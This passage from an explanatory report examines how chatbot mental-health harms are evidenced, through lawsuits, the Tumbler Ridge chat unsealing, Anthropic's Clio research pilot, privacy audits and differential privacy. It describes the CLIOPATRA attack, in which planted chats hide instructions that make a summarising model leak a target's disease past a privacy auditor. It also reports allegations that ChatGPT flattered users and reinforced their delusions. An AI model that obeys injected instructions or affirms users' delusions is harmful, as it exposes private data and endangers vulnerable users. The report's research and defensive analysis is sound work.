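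| Record | Who decides what is in it | How much weight it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff's lawyers | Fairly good for quoted messages, weak for why somebody fell ill or died |
| Discovery records | Both sides, with a judge settling disputes | Strong for what the chatbot wrote and what the company knew, but outsiders can't check them |
| Unsealed records | The parties who filed them and the judge who opened them | As strong as other discovery records, and open to checking, but often only excerpts |
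| Trial findings | A jury or judge | Strongest, because both sides have challenged the evidence, but about particular plaintiffs |

In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found prominent social media companies liable at trial for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *ANALYSIS: Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Chatbot cases are at a much earlier stage.

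### What a court can compel

Some people who say a chatbot harmed them have never seen the chats. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that he allegedly sent these to her family, colleagues and clients. She can get the reports from their recipients, but the conversations that produced them are in his account. He is unlikely to donate them to a researcher, so discovery may be the only way to learn whether ChatGPT questioned his story or added to it.

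A court can also order a company to disclose internal discussions. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in October 2025 to hand over Slack messages and emails about training and the deletion of data from a library of pirated books. OpenAI had argued that the documents were confidential, but the judge found that most of them weren't legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

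A similar order in a harm case could test one of the most serious allegations against OpenAI. Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 claim that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has said that some testers of the update it withdrew in April 2025 thought the model felt slightly off. The testers' original messages would show how strongly they worded their concerns and whom they told.

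The outcome of a lawsuit can depend on what the company knew and when. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Dated classifier scores and reviewers' notes, if any exist, would support or undermine that defence.

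Plaintiffs may also be able to obtain test results through discovery. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that companies can face extensive discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments well before trial, even in cases they eventually win. Plaintiffs could ask for numbers OpenAI has never published, such as the false-positive rate behind its estimate for psychosis and mania, or the rate of non-compliant replies before the drop it announced in October 2025.

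Unless a court has ordered the company to keep it, a chat that a user deletes may be gone before the family thinks of suing, and no court can then compel the company to produce it. In May 2025 the judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, but by October the court had ended that continuing duty, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

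### Garcia, Raine and the coordinated cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought in October 2024 over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, according to the lawyers who brought it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. An article on Mondaq adds that the May 2025 ruling left open whether the chatbot was a "product", and that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The case showed that a suit like this can survive an early challenge, but it produced no finding about why the teenager died.

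The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint and OpenAI's reply are public, but the court has not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death.

In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others in California. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and that Adam's father opposed it. Until a new judge took over, the order paused all 12 cases and barred motions to force the other side to hand over records. Six months later the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

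By December the group had grown to 33 cases, and none appears to have reached trial. The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal explains that OpenAI calls it a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

The delay may eventually produce better evidence. The plaintiffs who petitioned for the grouping said they expected to examine terabytes of data and question numerous witnesses. The cases involve the same company and often the same model, so dozens of families could use one set of internal documents about GPT-4o. Allan Brooks, whose million-word chat Adler analysed, is one of the plaintiffs.

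Other cases are proceeding separately. OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. In March 2026 the law firm Edelson (2026) filed what it calls the first wrongful-death suit over Google's Gemini, on behalf of the father of a 36-year-old man who died by suicide.

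### Opening the Tumbler Ridge chats

On 3 December 2026 a US federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, which had banned one of the shooter's accounts months before the attack without telling the police.

To keep the logs sealed, OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual access to court records. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a Canadian Press story, describes its reasons. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that in more than a month nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. The province itself opposed sealing. OpenAI also cited the continuing police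 investigation, although the police had not asked for secrecy. Finally, it cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

She added that a blanket request was particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations. *Mother Jones* had run two articles about them that autumn.

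Corley allowed only narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, including tactical advice on making explosives or other weapons. She refused their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. In her view, a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including how it responded to her alleged requests for violent sexual fantasies. Corley set the release for 8 December, excluding the chats about weapons and explosives. The two sides have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing those chats.

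The released chats will be better evidence than anything in the complaints, because readers can see what came before and after each quotation. But they cover one extreme user, and they may not include everything she wrote, because the order concerns documents that the parties filed with their motions.

The lack of privacy objections is also not very reassuring, because the user is dead, as are the mother and brother she killed. A living user in the same position would probably have objected.

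### Twenty million other conversations

News organisations and authors who are suing OpenAI over copyright have won access to far more chats. They first asked for 120 million logs, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), then accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. A magistrate judge rejected this in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026.

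OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT reproduces the plaintiffs' articles, which leaves fewer than 2,000 that do. The court wanted the rest as well, because ordinary chats could show whether ChatGPT competes with the news. On privacy, Stein relied on the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order governing how the parties handle the records. He also reasoned that users had voluntarily sent their words to OpenAI, unlike people whose telephones the government taps.

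A sample this large would be useful for studying rare harms. If it represents ordinary use and a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the sample would contain about 2,000 cases, and sampling error would be about 4%. Reviewers would still have to separate those cases from a classifier's false positives.

But the plaintiffs' experts got the logs to study copyright, and the court did not open them to psychiatrists or the public. Even if a researcher could run a delusion classifier on the logs, the chats alone wouldn't show what happened to the users afterwards. The copyright case may not reach a jury, because in September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein to decide its main questions without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

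Plaintiffs in a harm case could ask for a similar sample. It could show how often ChatGPT flatters people in ordinary conversations, which would help fill the gap left by the study of 19 donated logs. A judge would have to decide again whether the request was relevant and proportionate, and Stein's ruling doesn't bind the California court hearing the 33 cases.

Users as well as OpenAI would resist any such request. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that accuses the company of letting "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

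### A dead relative's chats

Families may need to sue to get the chats, but without the chats they may not know they have a case, and their lawyers have little to put in a complaint.

Adam Raine's parents could read his private chatbot conversations because they could search his devices. Mathias Habib's family waited longer. Lebanese police investigated his devices, and the family says it went three months without information.

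Finding the relevant conversations is harder still when the person who died wasn't the user. The estate of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, who was 83, is suing over his conversations with ChatGPT, which allegedly confirmed his belief that she was a threat to him. Those conversations would not be in any account of hers.

If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI can cite it to refuse relatives who ask for a dead user's conversations. Corley's ruling weakens that argument. But she was deciding whether to seal court records and found only that OpenAI had failed to make its case, so another court could disagree if it heard better arguments.

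Privacy is a reason to hesitate before giving families the full chat log. Suppose a student spends a year telling ChatGPT about a relationship that she has hidden from her parents, and then dies by suicide. Her parents have a strong interest in the final weeks, but she may have chosen a chatbot because they would never read what she wrote. A court could let lawyers and experts read the whole log first and pass on only the parts that bear on her death, whereas a family whose only access was through her unlocked phone would see all of it.

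### The states' cases and the Character.AI sale

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and failure to discourage suicide. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

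These complaints are no stronger as evidence than those of private plaintiffs. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones.

Discovery could be quite different in a lawsuit brought by a state than in one brought by a family. A family has to connect one person's death to one set of chats. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public will want to compare what the company told people with what its own tests and staff had found. Discovery in the state's case should therefore focus more on safety tests and internal figures on how common the harms are, which cover users who were never ill enough to sue.

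States have also intervened over what happens to old chats when a chatbot company fails. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), states that user data will move with the service but the accounts and data of under-18s will not.

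Excluding the children's chats from the sale protects some of the company's most sensitive records. But those chats may also be the only evidence of what its chatbot characters told children whose parents haven't yet checked the conversations. If the bankrupt company deletes the chats after the sale, courts and researchers won't be able to recover them.

### Which harms reach a courtroom

Lawsuits overrepresent the worst outcomes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' petition involve a death, compared with about 2% of the Human Line Project's reports. A death can justify years of expensive litigation, whereas somebody like Nora, who recovered, has much less to gain from suing.

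Survivors also sue. Two of the cases that Tech Justice Law filed in October 2026 concern people who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic and who are now recovering. In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder sued over delusions and a suicide attempt that he blames on ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. These plaintiffs' injuries were still severe, and they came to see the chatbot as the cause.

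Whether a harm leads to a lawsuit also depends on the potential defendant. OpenAI has the most users and plenty of money, so we would expect it to face more suits than a small company whose chatbot was equally harmful. Character.AI is now a much poorer target than it was when Garcia sued. And if someone becomes deluded while using a model on their own computer, there may be no company with a log of the conversation.

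A few law firms also select many of the cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law brought all seven of the November 2025 suits, and such complaints tend to describe ChatGPT's design in similar ways. This is weak evidence that the users had similar experiences, because the same lawyers wrote the descriptions. Like the support group's reports, the 33 cases can't be used to estimate a rate of harm.

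Settlements also distort the evidence. A settlement can spare a family years in court, but it ends discovery, and the records already exchanged can stay private. If companies settle the cases with the most damaging records and fight the rest, the cases that reach trial will make chatbots look safer than they are.

Outsiders can sometimes get sealed court records opened. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit in Georgia, a technology law clinic at New York University asked the court to unseal part of the record. Neither side opposed the request, and the judge granted it in *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), finding no harm to anyone's privacy that clearly outweighed the public interest. Unsealing applies only to records filed with the court, so it would not reach internal messages that one side's lawyers read but never filed.

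## Outside access to usage data, and the privacy at stake

Judges can unseal a chat only after somebody has sued over it, so outsiders can't learn from court records how common a harm is. The public still depends on the chatbot companies for that information. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and Anthropic found severe reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations. Outsiders can't repeat either measurement because the companies hold the conversations.

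A company can still report honestly on itself, and Anthropic's figures were unflattering to Claude. But the company decides what to measure and whether to measure it again. When OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025, Platformer hoped for new ones within six months or a year to show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms. OpenAI's update four months later included no new estimates.

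OpenAI has offered up to $2 million in grants to independent researchers who study AI and mental health. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) point out that each grant was worth between $5,000 and $100,000, while the median project grant from the main US funder of mental health research was $642,918 in 2024. Their bigger objection is that OpenAI withheld its records of how people use its products, which would have helped researchers more than the money. They have also found that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who accept its funding.

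Some researchers get access through private partnerships with companies. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that advised the Raine family's lawyers, complains that these partnerships are short, one-off and require inside contacts. The researcher has to trust that the data are complete, and may hesitate to publish anything that would annoy the company. The center would prefer something like the Sentinel System, which US drug regulators use. In that system, researchers send questions to the hospitals and insurers that hold patients' records, and receive only the answers.

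### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic tried a similar arrangement in 2026, which it describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Three outside groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic ran them through Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), its tool for summarising large groups of chats. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic already had relationships with all three.

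Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from consumer accounts in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude.ai chats, and METR studied sessions with the programming tool Claude Code. The researchers received tallies and descriptions of clusters, which Anthropic has also made public, but never saw any of these users' conversations.

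Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It could not block a finding for being embarrassing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly because the clusters described how users got around safeguards. Staff told the researchers which clusters they had changed and why. The confidentiality exception could matter more in a study of delusions, where a company might consider its classifiers' error rates confidential.

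None of the three groups studied delusions or self-harm. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

Oxford's study comes closest to examining psychological harm. Its early results show that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. The tallies don't show whether the user's attitude or Claude's behavior came first. They also can't distinguish a user who is pleased with good advice from one who is pleased that Claude believes his paranoid delusion.

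### What the pilot's method could measure

A future group could use the same arrangement to check Anthropic's rate of severe reality distortion. The group could turn the published severity scale into a multiple-choice question and have Claude answer it for each of 250,000 new conversations. At a rate of one in 1,300, the sample would contain about 190 severe cases, with a sampling error of about 14%. For a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the sample would contain only about 25 cases, and the error would be about 39%.

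Errors in the labels would be harder to deal with. Because the researchers can't read the chats, they can't count how many of the 190 are false positives. They could measure the error rates on WildChat, but its users lean towards casual and creative writing. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and it removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled Claude.

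The company also warns against using descriptions of clusters to estimate how common a harm is. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation without giving it the option to answer "nothing", it will find something wrong in all of them. Clio's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a summary can describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same chats will also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends counting cases with classifiers and using clusters only to describe them, as Sharma and colleagues did.

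No one has validated Clio's published accuracy for studying delusion reinforcement. The original tests measured how well it identified a chat's topic, not how well it judged the chatbot's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Such a study needs both judgements.

The pilot's rules also make small categories hard to study, because they suppress any group with too few users. Anthropic used the same tool on 250,000 conversations for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and reported that requests violating its election policies made up about 0.002% of US conversations. If that figure comes from the sample alone, it represents at most five conversations. An outside group would probably not have been shown such a small category.

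The pilot would also miss harm that builds over many chats, because it did not follow users over time. The Center for Humane Technology considers such tracking one of the most important things to add.

Letting a few outsiders read a sample of chats would solve the labelling problem. Privacy is a serious objection, but companies already make exceptions. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes OpenAI paying outside workers to read users' chats. A company that can do that to improve its product could also let a dozen vetted clinicians read 2,000 chats to check a rate of harm, on its own premises and under similar confidentiality terms. It would need to tell users first. The work would still expose private conversations to more people, so the sample should be no larger than the check requires.

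Publishing the chats would be much riskier, even without names. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an experiment on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had released after redacting some details. A language model with web search could often match a project described in an interview to a published paper, which narrowed down the possible interviewees and sometimes identified one. A long chat about someone's marriage or illness would contain at least as many clues.

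### What the privacy audit tested

Summaries reveal less than transcripts, but they can still leak private information. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other recognisable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped the conversations and summarised each group. When the summaries quoted examples from the chats, those for 50 of the 52 groups containing planted strings leaked at least one. Publishing summaries only for groups of at least 25 conversations and deleting recognisable strings reduced these leaks to zero.

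Clio is supposed to paraphrase, so that leak rate doesn't apply to it. The protection's drawback still applies, because the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32, and a small group might be the first sign of a new harm. The test also made redaction look easier than it is, since the program that deleted the strings knew what patterns to look for and would have no pattern for a description like "the only vet in a village of 300 people".

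Before releasing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to see whether it could identify users. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more on offer. Anthropic asked it to imagine a competent and determined outsider who could use the open web, public records and the best AI models. An attack would count as successful if it linked a person to a chat, revealed a sensitive fact about someone, exposed a small group, or disclosed an organisation's secret plans.

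The lab didn't identify anybody, but it linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the software, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. A higher minimum would make rare harms even harder to see.

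The audit is good evidence that an outsider who reads these particular results can't easily find out who wrote the chats. It assumed the attacker would work only from published material, so it did not test what happens when someone plants chats in the data beforehand.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

That possibility had been public since March 2026. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they had built. Their attacker already knows a few facts about a target and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker adds chats that resemble the target's, so that the system groups them together. Instructions hidden in the added chats make the summarising model reveal what the target wrote. The minimum cluster size gives no protection, because nearly all the chats in the cluster come from the attacker.

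The researchers targeted 100 artificial medical chats, testing each one separately among real conversations from WildChat. In every test, the attacker knew the person's age, gender and at least one symptom. The table shows how often the attack produced an answer the attacker could trust.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Symptoms known | Other chats in the sample | Targets whose disease the attack extracted |
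|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

The widely quoted 65% comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models, although Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. The attack worked much less often with Claude, and it became harder as the sample grew. When it did produce an answer, the answer was right every time with Claude and 98% of the time with Qwen. Guessing the disease from the known facts, without Clio's output, was right for 22% of targets in the one-symptom test.

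A success rate of 2% is too high for a system that handles millions of people's chats. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy has to hold for everyone, including people with unusual conditions. They also tested Clio's final safeguard, its privacy auditor, on 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it passed every one. More than half got the best possible privacy score, partly because the auditing model treated age, gender and common illnesses as too general to identify anyone.

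Anthropic responded promptly when Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem. It acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and listed protections it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on who could use Clio. Five months after the paper appeared, the company announced the pilot, which gave outsiders a way to use Clio.

In the appendix to the pilot, Anthropic calls an attack with planted chats possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know the dates of the sample or the researchers' questions in advance. The planted chats would have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster and get past automated and human reviewers.

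Random sampling makes the attack much harder. Suppose Claude users have 50 million conversations during the study and Anthropic samples 250,000. The target's chat then has a 0.5% chance of being sampled. If the attack works on 2% of sampled targets, its overall chance of success is one in 10,000. The attacker must also plant thousands of chats so that enough of them are sampled.

Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. An outside researcher, or a friend of one, might know a study's design in advance and have a reason to plant chats. Anthropic's point about secret dates is also weaker against such a person. METR's study, for example, compared conversations from before and after a model release, so someone who knew the plan might have guessed roughly when to act. Human reviewers may also miss the attack, because one version disguised the stolen information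 as an innocuous topic. Annamalai and colleagues think an audit is most useful when it assumes an attacker stronger than any who seems likely today.

The Imperial audit and the attack tested different things, so their results don't conflict. Nobody has shown that the published Claude data expose a real person. But Anthropic's protection depends partly on the attack being too much trouble, which could change as AI agents make it easier to run many accounts. Before the pilot, Ted, a privacy consultant, wrote in *Research highlight* that Clio might not need a mathematical guarantee, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing its data publicly, a reason that no longer applied after the pilot.

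### A guarantee made of noise

Differential privacy provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker will do. The system adds random noise, so that the published result would be nearly as likely if any one record were missing. Formally, for two sets of data that differ by a single record, and for any possible set of results:

chance of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

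The inequality must also hold with the two sets of data swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, often zero for simple counts. Including Nora's chat can multiply the chance of any result by at most about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, and by at most about 2.7 at ε = 1.

The system can add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to a count before publishing it. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt), so at ε = 1 the published count is within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time.

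| True count | Usual published range at ε = 1 | Usual published range at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 997 to 1,003 | 970 to 1,030 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |

A count of 1,000 hardly changes at ε = 1, but a count of 3 becomes unreliable. A reader who sees "3" can't tell whether there were one, three or six cases, and this uncertainty protects the people counted. If the system published small counts accurately, someone who knew about two of the cases could learn that there was a third.

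Noise added for privacy changes a count by a smaller percentage when there are more cases, even if those cases are a tiny share of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues found about 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion among 1.5 million. Differential privacy noise at ε = 1 would usually change that count by no more than 0.3%, far less than labeling errors could. A company that counts enough conversations can therefore publish the overall rate of a rare harm with a strong privacy guarantee, so privacy isn't a valid reason to withhold it.

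Detailed breakdowns are harder. If the 1,140 cases were spread evenly over 20 countries and 10 age groups, each cell would hold about six, and noise of up to 3 could hide a doubling of that number. The noise would completely hide a new harm with only four known cases.

These calculations protect one conversation at a time. If Nora has 20 chats in the sample, removing her could change the count by 20, so protecting all her chats together takes noise 20 times as large. At ε = 1, a count would then usually be within 60 of the truth. An error of 60 is tolerable in a count of 1,140, where it is about 5%, but the error could be larger than a count of 50. The company could reduce the noise by counting each user only once, but would then have to decide how to combine a user's chats.

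### Urania

Adding noise to a number is easy, but Clio publishes written descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, worked out how to give such descriptions a formal guarantee. Urania, which they built at Google, works as follows:

1. As in Clio, language models summarise each conversation and turn the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the centres of the clusters, with noise added. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
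3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords each from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. A language model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The last step makes an attack like CLIOPATRA much harder. The model that writes the description receives no text from the chats, so it can't copy a patient's story or follow an instruction hidden in one. A planted chat can influence at most five keywords.

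Each step that draws on private data uses up some of the privacy allowance, and the steps' ε values add up. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, unprotected version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
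| None | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

Even Urania's "high" privacy setting is loose by the usual standards. Its total ε is 5, including 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list, so one conversation could make a result up to 148 times as likely. At this setting, Urania produced about 300 clusters, compared with 3,700 at the lowest privacy setting.

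When Liu and colleagues raised the privacy level from very low to low, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. They can't tell which topics disappeared, but small ones are the most likely. The fixed keyword list also makes new harms harder to find. If nobody has put "awakening" or "chosen one" on it, a cluster of users who believe they are waking a conscious AI might be described as a group interested in technology and philosophy.

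Language models comparing the two kinds of summaries picked Urania's at least 62% of the time, so the descriptions that remain aren't necessarily worse. But when a model scored each kind separately, both averaged under 1.4 out of 5.

Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on Urania. At ε = 25, a setting with almost no formal protection, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct with Claude models, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50 the figure rose to 65%, and with Qwen models it was 100%. Even weak noise therefore makes the attacker's answers less trustworthy, but it doesn't reliably stop the attack.

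For rare harms, the best compromise is probably to publish counts and restrict access to descriptions. A company could have a classifier count cases of delusion reinforcement and publish the total with noise at ε = 1. It could give detailed descriptions of small clusters only to vetted researchers who agree not to share them. This wouldn't protect users from the company itself, which would still hold every chat.

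### What the law requires companies to reveal

A company can end a voluntary programme whenever it likes. Laws and official investigations can be harder to avoid, but most of them yield information other than how often harm occurs.

| Route | Position in December 2026 | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Seven companies received orders in September 2025 | Answers about how companies test for and monitor harm |
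| California's SB 243 | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | Number of crisis referrals and descriptions of safety procedures |
| State attorneys general's letter | A request without the force of law | Independent audits, if companies agree |
| EU AI Act | Incident duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents |
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT's extra duties start by January 2027 | Risk assessments, audits and data for approved researchers |

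The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots do, especially to children. The FTC can demand this information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law. The answers may include internal rates of harm, but they go to the FTC, and the public may wait a long time for a report. The agency began a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

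California's SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which the law defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Character.AI clearly fits, and ChatGPT probably does when people use it for company. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data.

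A count of referrals is a poor measure of the rate of harm. If one company reports 400,000 referrals and another 40,000, the first may have ten times as many users, a more sensitive classifier, or a chatbot that mentions a helpline whenever a user seems sad. A company that missed every suicidal user would report zero referrals. The law also doesn't require a count of delusions, so Nora would not appear in the figures.

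In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and "delusional" outputs. They asked for independent audits, with auditors free to publish without the company's approval. This would address the problem of companies judging themselves, but the letter isn't binding. The attorneys general could sue under existing consumer protection laws, as several states have since done against OpenAI. An audit that tested only prepared messages would not show how often harm occurs in real conversations.

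The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the European Commission's AI Office. A developer can report an incident only if it learns what happened to the user and sees a link to the model. Like reports of drug side effects, these reports could reveal a new danger quickly but can't show how common it is. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish each report.

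The Digital Services Act could give researchers much better data. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including harm to users' physical and mental well-being. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study these risks. Researchers without this approval can get only publicly accessible data, which excludes private chats.

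It isn't clear whether the new duties cover the conversations where these harms occur. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. A person who talks to ChatGPT all night about a conspiracy may never trigger a web search. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not for private messaging. But OpenAI must also assess systems related to the search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function among them.

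If regulators accept that argument, a researcher could start by asking for statistics instead of chats. The request could cover the number of EU users whom OpenAI's classifier marks for possible psychosis or mania each week, the total number of users, and the results of any human checks on marked and unmarked accounts. With those figures, an outsider could correct the rate for the classifier's mistakes and see how much of the 0.07% remains.

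## Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Even an exact count of ChatGPT users with psychosis wouldn't show how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Some were ill before they started using it, and others would have become ill that year anyway. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis deserves its own diagnosis, uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" instead because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it.

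### Four claims about one illness

People who link a chatbot to somebody's psychosis may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it for Nora |
|---|---|
| She used a chatbot while she was ill | A dated chat from the week she went to hospital |
| Her illness shaped the chats | Questions about the van that grew stranger as she slept less |
| The chats made her illness worse | Signs that more sceptical replies would have left her less ill, or ill for a shorter time |
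| She would not have become ill without the chats | Signs that she would have stayed well if she had never opened ChatGPT |

Nora's chat log could show that she used ChatGPT while ill and that her fears shaped what she typed. Both could be true even if ChatGPT did her no harm. To show that it harmed her, we would need to know how she would have fared without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to compare groups of people.

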